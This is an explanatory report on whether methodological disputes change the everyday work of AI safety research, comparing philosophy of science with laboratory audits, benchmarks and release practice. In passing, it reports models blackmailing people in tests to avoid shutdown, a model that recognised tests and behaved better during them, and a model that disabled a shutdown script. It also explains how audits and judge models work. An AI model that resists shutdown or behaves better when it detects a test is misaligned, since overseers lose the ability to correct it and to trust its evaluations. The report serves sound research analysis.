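# Whether methodological debates shape the day-to-day practice of AI safety research

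## What the question asks and which disputes it concerns

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or what they value (researchers dispute which). An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, the numbers the network calculates as it produces an answer.

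This report asks how far methodological debates change the routine practice of AI safety research, which includes choosing projects, building and running experiments or tests, analysing the results and reporting them. A methodological debate is a dispute about a field's aims, its methods or what counts as evidence. It is broader than a dispute about a single finding, such as whether a bug spoiled an experiment. Researchers could disagree about fundamentals and still do the same daily work. Because the question is about cause and effect, the answer does not depend on who is right in these debates.

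### Three kinds of work

An engineer who trains models to behave safely often starts from a fault. For example, several leading models of 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, describes the repair in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His team made example conversations for the model to imitate, situations in which the model acts and receives a score, and artificial data for teaching a second model how to give the scores. In a 2026 study, Anthropic set AI agents to do this kind of repair. Each repair had to raise the model's score on a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test items) without lowering its capability. The study measured success as the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that the repair closed, so a repair that lifts a score from 60 to 90 out of 100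 closes three quarters of the gap. For deception, the best repair also held up over longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger.

An evaluator tests a model before release, and much of the work is inventing situations and reading what the model did in them. In the automated audits that Leike describes, a person gives an auditing agent, itself an AI model, a scenario to investigate. For example, the model under test might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, or face a shutdown it can avert only by harming humans. The auditing agent tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a separate judge model reads the exchange and scores it. The evaluator then has to decide how far to trust the scores, because the judge may have graded badly, or the model may have recognised the test (known as evaluation awareness) and behaved accordingly. Some of the results go into a system card, the document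 in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic helped audit the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. While the model ran, the team subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with evaluation awareness and looked at how the model's behaviour in the tests changed. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind recounts the case in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) and recommends first trying the tools that take the least effort: rewording the prompt, reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer, or training a small classifier on its internal activity. Nanda's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a line of work is making progress, and to drop it if not.

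### Four disputes

Researchers disagree about whether to start from theory or from experiments on present models. Alex Altair works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how a powerful one would behave. In *Agent foundations* (2025) he says that he spends his days reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems, and that he has never felt the need to run an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and in his view today's models do not display the thing he wants to understand. Leike's team trains and tests the models it has. Its goal is a model that does alignment research as well as people do, at a stage when people can still read and check the work. The disagreement depends on how far results on today's models carry over to much more capable ones. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on the field's foundations, describes a range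 of positions, from the view that success with weaker systems is enough for stronger ones to the view that it gives no information about them at all. Neither Altair nor Leike is quite at an extreme. Leike expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people cannot follow what models do, and Altair grants that experiments suit other questions, such as how existing models are dangerous. A commenter on Altair's essay objected that humans and current models are both agents of a sort, and that a theory that makes no predictions about either gives little reason to trust it about anything stronger.

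Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a prominent supporter of that programme. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), who consider it a mistake, report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that he hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Supporters of full understanding argue that outward behaviour may fit several explanations, and that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, also points to progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit, a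 set of interacting parts of the network, that contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. The essay's author and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that they built to be easier to read. The author concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. Nanda's team, which gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal in 2025, judges work by its usefulness. It asks for a proxy task, an objective task, testable today, on which success should indicate progress towards a goal that nobody can test yet.

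One dispute is over what alignment should aim at. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, complain that the field has no clear shared understanding of the word, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that a step towards alignment in one sense can be a step back in another. Part of the disagreement is about how much models should rely on their own values rather than on rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, generally prefer to give Anthropic's models good values and judgment, with only a few absolute prohibitions. Part of their reason is an empirical belief that the effects of narrow training spread, so that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might come to put covering itself above helping. Boaz Barak, who works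 on alignment at OpenAI, replies in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) that people need to be able to debate the rules, settle them, and then rely on models to follow them. He would have models use moral intuition in situations nobody foresaw, but to interpret people's rules, not to make up their own. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt the goal of a fully aligned model, because nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model.

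The dispute over what behavioural tests can show is partly about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it was roughly 8% when Lindsey's team suppressed the model's evaluation awareness. Nanda's team concludes that the original tests had measured the model's ability to spot a test. Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but still the best measure of alignment available, and he thinks evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement over 2025. He cites a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, which ended up both less aware of tests and less misaligned after Anthropic removed a dataset that had caused much of the awareness. That is good evidence about one model from one company, and Leike declines to speak for the others. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Nanda's team studied a scenario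 in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, which looked like resistance. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, and it complied every time once the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority.

### Where a debate could act

A debate could affect four parts of this work. The first is the choice of project, such as whether a team studies deception or bias. The second is the choice of method, such as whether the team reads transcripts, probes the network or proves a theorem. The third is reporting, meaning which results and caveats go into the paper or the system card. The fourth is interpretation, meaning what researchers conclude from the results.

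A methodological debate can change how a researcher interprets a result without changing her project, method or report. Suppose a manager asks an evaluator to test whether a new model deceives its users. She runs the company's standard 400 scenarios, the judge model flags deception in two of them, and she enters 0.5% in the company's standard release form, which has no field for doubts. She would have concluded that the model rarely deceives, but she has been following the argument about behavioural tests. She therefore concludes that the model either rarely deceives or often notices the test, and that her data cannot distinguish the two. If she has time next quarter, she might ask an interpretability colleague to repeat the test with evaluation awareness suppressed, and then the debate would have changed her method as well.

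The dispute over rules and values may be a real example of this. Barak suspects that Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for its own models, differ partly because the companies choose to publish different things, and less because they train differently. When he gave prompts to both companies' models for a lecture, the answers were more alike than different. That informal trial cannot settle the question, and similar answers could come from different training. Anthropic does use its constitution in training, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use both when the model learns from examples and when it learns from scores. But the opposed philosophies of the two documents are weak evidence that the companies' day-to-day work differs as much.

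The four places also differ in how much of researchers' time they take up. Leike reports that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions of taste, such as which idea is worth pursuing. An argument that affected only those decisions would barely show in a record of researchers' hours, but it could determine what they work on the rest of the time.

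### What counts as influence

Here, a methodological debate influences routine practice if practice would have been different without the debate. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to be indirect: who changed course and when, what comparable groups that never had the debate did, and what reasons researchers give for their choices.

The definition rules out some things that look like influence. Citing a debate in a paper's introduction does not count if the researchers then run the experiment they had already planned. A change of vocabulary does not count either if the work stays the same. Even a large change in practice may have nothing to do with argument. At the start of 2025, Leike's colleagues wrote most of their research code by hand. By January 2026, Claude wrote almost all of it and did most of the transcript reading too. This transformed the researchers' daily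 work, but it happened because the models had become good enough, not because of the field's debates.

It is harder to tell whether methodological debate caused the growth of experimental work. Adam Shimi, in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), recalls that around 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theory-minded organisation, was pretty much the whole field. Seven years later, experimental and applied work had far outgrown conceptual work in people, papers and prestige. Shimi's explanation is that applied work fitted existing machine-learning conferences and used skills that universities already taught. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), attributes the trend to a selection effect, in which newcomers who pick easy problems soon have results to show and keep their morale and funding, while those who pick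 hard problems get stuck and leave. Both wanted more conceptual work, and people who dislike a trend seldom attribute it to the other side's better arguments. Still, their explanations are plausible enough that the trend alone doesn't prove that the debate influenced practice.

A debate can also influence practice by keeping it as it was. A good argument might persuade a laboratory to keep a theory group it would otherwise have closed, and an outside observer, seeing no change, could wrongly conclude that the debate had no effect. Some debates, though, may have little to change. One critic of *An ambitious vision for interpretability* attacked the goal of full understanding as unattainable, but then reported liking most of the research programmes in question and thought it quite plausible that the two sides did not disagree much on what to do.

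There are four competing views on how much methodological debates influence practice. The independence view is that they leave routine practice largely unaffected. The agenda view is that they shape practice by determining which projects people start, fund and stop. The results-first view is that results, failures and incentives change practice, and methodological argument mostly follows. The rules view is that debates affect practice when they become requirements, forms, software defaults or law.

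## The view that everyday research does not depend on methodological debate

People can be good at something without being able to explain how they do it. Lipton (2005), a philosopher of science, applies this to research in *The truth about science*. People learn to juggle by imitating jugglers, and a perfect account of the physics would help them little. Lipton grants that philosophers' accounts of science are often wrong, and he thinks even a correct one would come in the wrong form to help a working scientist.

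On the independence view, if research is a skill that people learn by example, they can keep practising it while the general account of it is disputed, and the outcome of that dispute may not affect their work next week.

### Learning from solved problems

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known argument for this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that science students learn their trade from exemplars, solved problems that they copy and extend. Every physics student memorises Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, but must adapt it to each kind of problem. For a falling stone of mass m, the student writes mg = ma, where g is the strength of gravity. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ, she writes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). There is no rule for getting from the general law to the second equation, so she works through examples until she can see a new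 problem as similar to an old one.

Kuhn thought that research at the frontier works the same way. Galileo studied a ball that rolls down one slope and up another, and saw a pendulum with a tiny weight as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid, extended pendulum as a set of Galileo's tiny ones joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing out of a hole like Huygens's pendulum. They could extend earlier solutions without first agreeing on what makes a good explanation.

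Researchers can even disagree about basic definitions. Kuhn describes an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes because helium behaves like one in the theory of gases, while the physicist said no because it shows no molecular spectrum. They had learned the word from different solved problems, and both could carry on working.

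Kuhn supported his claims with historical cases he picked himself, which is a weak test. *Testing philosophical claims about science* raises this problem with another of his claims, that scientists with different paradigms talk past each other. (A paradigm is the body of theory, methods and exemplars a field takes for granted.) Some case studies support that claim and others contradict it, and there has been little systematic testing. His account of learning is more secure, because anyone who has taken a physics course can check it against their own experience.

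### Experiments, instruments and shared tasks

Kuhn's scientists share a theory, but Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters often do not need one, and that experiment can develop independently of theory. David Brewster, for example, discovered much of what physicists knew in the early nineteenth century about how polarised light behaves. He believed that light consisted of particles at a time when the wave theory was gaining acceptance, and his measurements remained useful to physicists who accepted the wave theory.

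Hacking's other main example is the microscope. Biologists had used microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained in the 1870s that the image depends on diffraction, the bending of light around small objects. They had learned by practice to distinguish real structures from flaws in the image. One check is to look at the same sample with two instruments. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear in the same arrangement under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work on different physical principles. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both instruments produced the same false pattern. Biologists can rely on this check whatever their views on the philosophy of evidence.

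Large projects need people with different theories and standards to work together. In *Image and Logic* (1997), Peter Galison describes how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics do this in what he calls a trading zone. He compares them to traders who have no common language and develop a simplified one that covers only what they exchange. For example, when physicists and engineers worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War, the theorist Julian Schwinger learned to express his results as simple equivalent circuits, which engineers could use without following the field theory behind them. Galison also argues that theories and instruments change at different times, so experimenters can keep using the same apparatus through an upheaval in theory.

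Joan Fujimura argues in *Constructing 'Do-able' Problems in Cancer Research* (1987) that when scientists choose problems, they look for ones they can carry out. This requires three levels of work to fit together: the tasks in the experiment, the staff and equipment of the laboratory, and the demands of funders, colleagues and regulators. A cancer researcher might be persuaded that her field focuses too much on genes and too little on diet. She may still run the same experiment, because her laboratory is full of equipment for studying genes, her two students are trained to use it, and her grant pays for nothing else.

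Fujimura's account is good evidence that persuading the researcher is often not enough to change the research. It is weaker evidence that debate has no influence, because a critic who persuaded the funder would change which problems the laboratory could work on.

### What scientists say about method

In 1979 and 1980 the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 biochemists who studied how cells make ATP, a molecule that cells use to move and briefly store energy. They describe the design in *A possible history of the field*, a chapter of their book *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984). The 34 were about half of the British and American scientists who had published more than an occasional paper on the subject. The interviews averaged between two and a half and three hours. The sociologists transcribed the recordings in full and collected all the passages on each topic in one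 file.

*Putting Philosophy to Work* (Mulkay and Gilbert, 1981), which Riesch summarises in *On the philosophical talk of scientists*, examines how biochemists talked about Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should propose theories that experiments could refute, and then try to refute them. The biochemists would say that science follows Popper's method. When they talked about particular scientists, such as their rivals, they would describe human failings, and might say that a man who called himself a Popperian had clearly failed to act like one. Gilbert and Mulkay distinguish between formal settings, where scientists described research as logical and governed by evidence, and informal ones, where they also mentioned human and accidental influences. Scientists who endorse a rule in general may therefore not be using it to guide their work.

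The study has serious limits. It covers one specialty, all the interviewees were men, and many of them still remembered a laboratory director having to retract an announced breakthrough after a researcher apparently fabricated the results. People in such a field may be harsh about their rivals. The study also relies on talk and documents, without observing work in the laboratory. Gilbert and Mulkay warn that the interviewees' accounts varied so much that any coherent history made from them is fragile. For the same reason, the interviews cannot establish that the biochemists ignored Popper.

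The same interviews contain evidence that theory, at least, matters a great deal to daily work. In *Accounting for error*, another chapter of the book, the biochemists point out that competing theories usually lead to distinctive experiments. In the 1950s and early 1960s, most of the field believed that cells made ATP through an unidentified chemical intermediate, and laboratories spent years looking for it. One interviewee had worked on a candidate enzyme for nearly three years as a junior researcher. A rival theory, first published in 1961, held that the energy came from a difference in proton concentration and electrical potential across a membrane, so anyone who accepted it had no reason to keep looking for an intermediate.

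A defender of the independence view can reply that this was a dispute about how cells work, not about how to do biochemistry. One interviewee also thought that the search had produced valuable results even though its premise was wrong, which fits Hacking's account. The reply is harder to use in AI safety, where disputes about the subject and disputes about method are difficult to separate. For example, whether a model has stable goals is a question about the model, but the answer also determines what a behavioural test can measure.

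For his own, broader study, Riesch interviewed 40 academic scientists in physics, chemistry and biology, including four in a pilot. Of the other 36, about two thirds worked in Britain and a third in Paris. He also analysed 30 popular science books from the shortlists of a prize. Philosophy appeared in the books mostly as brief asides that marked the boundary of science. An author would mention that an idea made predictions to show that it belonged to science, or that it failed the test of simplicity to show that it didn't. Few of the asides explained how the test worked.

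Invoking Popper had become something like a badge of membership among scientists. Stephen Hawking called him a proponent of positivism, which Popper opposed. A physicist told Riesch that he accepted Popper's view completely, but he had described a method in which scientists keep the hypotheses they verify, and Popper denied that anyone can verify a theory. Half of the interviewees thought there must be more to science than refutation. A senior biologist had learned as a student that Popper was a dirty word but came to agree with him after years of research, so his practice seems to have changed his philosophy. If scientists who work in such different ways can all call themselves Popperians, an observer can learn little from the label about what they do.

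Riesch warns that his sample does not represent scientists in general and that his counts are approximate. He asked people directly about philosophy, so they may have given opinions they never use. He also partly disagrees with Gilbert and Mulkay. His interviewees often held that science needs both its logical and its human side, and he found no clear separation between the two ways of talking.

Published papers are also a poor record of what guides research. *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* (Tregoning, 2026) revives a complaint the immunologist Peter Medawar made on BBC radio in 1963, that the standard structure of a paper misrepresents how scientists work. Whether a paper cites Popper may be a poor guide to how much he influenced the research.

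Some scientists say that philosophy changed their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists Peter Medawar, John Eccles and Hermann Bondi among those who acknowledged a debt to him. Such statements could also be ways of signalling identity, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss all of them while accepting other scientists' claims to ignore philosophy.

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith took the opposite position in Web of Stories' *Karl Popper and the philosophy of science*, an interview recorded in 1997. He loved reading philosophy of science but thought that letting it influence research was far more likely to do harm than good. His main example was the statistician Karl Pearson, who refused on philosophical grounds to accept hereditary units that he could not observe. In Maynard Smith's opinion, this set genetics back by 20 years. The example is a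 good reason to be careful with philosophy, but it is also evidence against the independence view as a description of how research works, because Pearson's philosophy did affect his research. Lipton is less worried. He thinks scientists' instincts are too strong for philosophy to do them much damage, and that a little philosophy may help them notice that a practice which looks necessary is only a habit.

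### Quantum mechanics

Physicists have used quantum mechanics for a century without agreeing on what it says about the world. Part of the disagreement is about aims, since some physicists want the theory to describe reality and others want it only to predict what instruments will show. For its centenary the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and invited the people at an anniversary meeting as well. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports more than 1,100 responses. The most popular interpretations were these:

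| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The particle has no definite properties until the measurement forces it into a definite state | 36% |
| Epistemic approaches | The quantum state is only information, and the observer updates it | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | The particle had a definite position all along, and a wave guided it there | 7% |
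| Spontaneous collapse | The state becomes definite by itself, without needing a measurement | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought that their favourite was correct. The others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

These physicists can work together because their disagreement begins after the calculation. Suppose a physicist prepares electrons in a state that has an amplitude of 0.6 for the result "up" and 0.8 for "down". An amplitude is a number that the theory assigns to a possible result, and its square is the probability of that result. She squares 0.6 to get 0.36 and expects about 360 ups in 1,000 electrons. If she favours Copenhagen, she says that each electron took on a definite value when she measured it. If she favours many worlds, she says that both results occurred and that she sees one of them. A Bohmian says that the electron's starting position fixed the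 result, and that these positions vary so that 36% of the electrons come out up. All of them would design the same device and publish the same graph. Spontaneous collapse is a partial exception because it modifies the underlying equation and could in principle give different results, but no experiment has yet found evidence for the change.

An earlier, smaller poll gives an especially clear example of daily work that doesn't depend on interpretation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013), 21% of the respondents had switched interpretation several times, and one said that he sometimes did so several times a day. It is very unlikely that he redesigned his research each time. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down the *Nature* survey by career stage and finds a diversity of views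 in every generation, so the disagreement is not disappearing as older physicists retire.

The *Nature* percentages should be treated with caution because only about 7% of the e-mails sent received responses, and people who care about interpretation were probably more likely to answer. Tick-box answers to philosophical questions are also hard to interpret. Riesch mentions an informal survey of physicists in which 3% said that the Earth did not exist. Still, no plausible correction would turn the results into a consensus.

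John Bell's work is the difficult case for the independence view. After the Second World War, physicists in the United States had plenty of government money for using quantum mechanics, and philosophical questions were a low priority. In 1964 Bell, whose main job was in particle physics at CERN, took up one such question, whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. He found a way to test the idea that they do, together with the assumption that a measurement in one place cannot instantly affect a particle somewhere else.

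The argument is short in the form that John Clauser and colleagues gave it in 1969. Two particles fly apart to two physicists, Alice and Bob. Alice can make either of two measurements, with results A and A′, and Bob can make either of two others, with results B and B′. Each result is +1 or −1. Suppose all four answers exist in advance and neither physicist's choice affects the other particle. Then consider the quantity

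S = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. So S is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot be greater than 2. Alice and Bob can make only one measurement each on any pair, but they can estimate the average by combining results from many pairs. Quantum mechanics predicts that the average reaches about 2.83 for some pairs of particles. Experiments from the 1970s onwards agreed with quantum mechanics, and Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger received the 2022 Nobel Prize for this line of work.

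In 1991 Artur Ekert proposed using this result to let two people share a secret key. Each person receives one particle from each of many such pairs, and they set aside some of the pairs to estimate S. If an eavesdropper had measured the particles on the way, the average would be 2 or less, so a higher value means that nobody did. Some quantum communication laboratories now use Bell's inequality routinely. Practical work also influenced the interpretations. Gibney notes that some epistemic interpretations emerged in the early 2000s, when quantum computing and communication had led physicists to describe experiments in terms of information.

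Bell's work does not refute the independence view for most physicists in most years. Someone designing transistors in 1975 could safely ignore it. But Ekert's paper came 27 years after Bell's, and anyone who studied how physicists spent their working weeks in the 1970s would have concluded that the debate about foundations was irrelevant. The debate began to affect experiments once Bell had found a number on which the two sides disagreed. Physics may also be an unusually favourable field for the independence view, since disputes about statistics in psychology and medicine eventually changed how researchers plan and report studies.

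### Whether the argument applies to AI safety

Kuhn himself gives a reason for doubt. He thought that scientists rarely argue about methods while they share a paradigm, but that they debate legitimate methods and problems often and deeply before their field has its first one. Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet agreed on what counts as good work. The dispute between Altair and Leike over experiments on present models fits that description. If the field has no paradigm, its members cannot rely on shared exemplars as Kuhn's physicists do, and the most famous argument for the independence view does not apply to them.

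Even so, the debates may change little. Kuhn also thought that arguments in such fields do more to define rival schools than to produce agreement. A methodological argument might influence a doctoral student's choice between agent foundations and interpretability, but it would not influence her again once she began learning from her supervisor's solved problems, as physics students do.

A stronger reply is that shared tools can serve some of the functions of a paradigm. Galison's engineers did not need Schwinger's theory, and Fujimura described how standard techniques for manipulating DNA, packaged with a theory of cancer genes, let laboratories with different interests take up the same kind of work. Similarly, an AI safety evaluator can use the rate of misbehaviour that Lindsey's team measured with evaluation awareness suppressed, without having an opinion on whether people will ever fully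 reverse engineer a network. Supporters and critics of pursuing full understanding can also train the same small classifier on a model's internal activity and compare scores.

The reply works less well for Altair, who shares few tools with people who train models. It also has a problem where the tools are most common, because researchers there can disagree about the results themselves. In the quantum case, all sides accept the figure of 36% and disagree about what explains it. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose when Lindsey's team suppressed evaluation awareness, and the methodological dispute is partly about which rate to believe. Hacking's biologists could trust what they saw because two different microscopes showed the same thing, but the AI researchers' loosely similar check gave differing results.

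Researchers who share tools may still lack shared exemplars, which are problems that the whole field regards as solved. A tool may spread quickly while researchers still disagree about whether it has solved anything. Interpretability researchers have few candidates for an exemplar. The circuit from 2022 is one, though even a supporter says that current techniques still fail the strictest tests.

The independence view is therefore more plausible for some AI safety work than for other work. An engineer can raise a model's score on a fixed benchmark without settling what alignment means, much as a physicist can calculate without choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics. But an evaluator deciding whether the benchmark measures alignment is taking part in the debate. How often evaluators get to make that decision depends on the tools and deadlines their employers give them.

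## What fixes routine work in AI laboratories and testing bodies

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. In the next 60 days its staff tested and released Claude Fable 5.1 (with Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model under looser restrictions) and then Claude Opus 5.5, publishing a system card with each release. They had little time to reconsider what alignment means for each card. Existing tests, the company's safety policy, the law and the release date had determined most of the work before it started.

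### Shared tests and software

Evaluation software makes some experiments much easier than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset of tasks, a solver that obtains the model's answers and a scorer that grades them. To run an existing test on a new model, an evaluator changes little more than the model's name. If she thinks the test measures the wrong thing, she has to write new tasks and perhaps a new scorer, and then she cannot compare her results with earlier ones.

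Anthropic built its auditing tool Petri on Inspect and released it in October 2025. Petri runs audits of the kind Leike describes, using an auditing model and a judge model, and the user only has to describe a situation in a few sentences. A month later, Anthropic included comparisons made with Petri in *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025).

Anthropic's main alignment test before a release works in much the same way. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, the company runs 2,300 sessions on each model, about two for each of 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigating model can invent a user's messages and the output of software tools, and it can rewind a conversation to try another approach. The judge scores roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*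 that the audit of Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios. If both figures count the same thing, the number of scenarios has grown by about three quarters.

Adding a scenario only requires writing it. Changing the scoring is harder because the new scores are no longer comparable with those of earlier models, and Anthropic relies on that comparison. It presented Opus 5 in July as its most aligned model so far on the audit, and made the same claim for Opus 5.5 in September. An evaluator with doubts about what the judge measures therefore has a practical reason to keep it unchanged and write more scenarios.

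### How benchmarks let machine learning grow without agreement

A machine learning benchmark has four parts, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025): a problem, a dataset split into training and test examples, a measure of success, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits. A program that reads 9,900 of the 10,000 test digits correctly scores 99% and ranks above one that scores 98%, whether or not researchers agree on why it works.

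Until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged progress by peer review and theoretical agreement, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), which draws on interviews and computational analysis. Funders were dissatisfied with the field's progress and cut back. The US government then steered researchers towards tasks of military and commercial interest on which it could measure progress. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had the money and authority to make shared tasks the norm. Koch and Peterson argue that the new system made clear what researchers were supposed to do, helped the field absorb newcomers quickly, and gave everyone the same measure of success.

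Universities and conferences also adopted the practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. An annual image-classification competition, held from 2010 to 2017 and based on the ImageNet dataset, became a showcase for deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Many researchers had looked down on that approach, but they could still see how it ranked. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might still not have accepted it.

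Koch and Peterson also think that benchmarks narrowed what researchers studied. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they cite several established methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, that faded quickly once deep learning took off around 2014. Deep learning models improve reliably with more data and computing power, so contests over accuracy favor them. Researchers also need publications, and when prestigious ones require a record score, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

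Koch and Peterson's explanation of the narrowing is only partly supported. The older methods may have faded because they were worse at things people wanted done, and there is no machine-learning field that developed without benchmarks to use as a comparison. Koch and Peterson attribute the decline only in part to benchmarks. The claim that benchmarks let people work together without a shared theory has stronger support, because even researchers who dislike benchmarks describe them that way.

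Complaints about the practice have not ended it. In May 2026, *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* still argued that the field values small gains on rankings over ideas. The paper cites evidence that the winner often depends on which test set the organisers chose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain.

### Access, computing power and release dates

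Outside testers depend on what a developer lets them use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and describes the terms in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). For capability testing, it had ten business days of access through an API, the interface that outside programs use to send text to a model and receive its replies. It used five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agreement was unpaid and covered only the model's effect on AI research and development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

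These terms excluded some questions in advance. METR did not try to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties, or whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies. Access through an API would also have limited METR's choice of methods. A tester who can only exchange text with a model cannot suppress a pattern of its internal activity, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. She can run only behavioural tests, even if she agrees that they are insufficient.

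Computing power and money also favour automated tests. Suppose that Opus 5.5 writes 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of 2,300 audit sessions. At the public price that Franzen gives, $20 per million tokens, those 46 million tokens would cost $920. If the text the model reads and the work of the other two models raised the bill tenfold, it would still be below $10,000. Tests with human experts are harder to arrange. For the later model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic recruited 16 participants for each of two exercises in its biological testing, apparently with 16 hours for the task, and graders then had to assess the reports. Evaluators can repeat the automated audit for every version of a model, which they can't do with tests that need 32 suitable people.

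Release dates limit the work further, since a test that takes four months cannot inform a release in two. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two months after Opus 4.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined the release in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*. The existing tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for automating AI research, so Anthropic based its decision to release the model on a survey of its own employees. Mowshowitz thought the decision was correct but that the formal procedure behind it had broken down. When Opus 5 came out in July, he complained in *Claude Opus 5: The System Card* that models still scored too near the maximum on the autonomy tests for the results to be informative.

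As an outside critic, he cannot know what Anthropic's staff would have done with more time, but his account fits the incentives. A team can run an old test on a new model within days, while a harder replacement takes longer to design and may be saturated by the time it is ready.

### Thresholds and legal duties

A safety framework turns a general worry into a list of questions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to judge whether each model has reached certain thresholds, as *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of these kinds.

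The framework also determines when evaluators can stop. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as though it does and applies the matching protections, after which the exact answer matters less. For models that are not its most capable, the company may also omit expensive work such as uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. It expects such trials would be unlikely to change its assessment.

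In May 2026, Anthropic skipped much of the manual testing of Claude Opus 4.8 because it already had a stronger model, Mythos, to compare it with. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*, accepted the reasoning but disliked the result, because he thinks testers need to stay in practice. The rule that allowed this changed the staff's question from whether Opus 4.8 was dangerous to whether it was more dangerous than Mythos.

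Laws create tasks in a similar way. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the general-purpose model code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5.5 includes watermarking designed to comply with the EU act. Staff had to build and test that watermark by the deadline, whatever they thought of watermarks as a safety measure.

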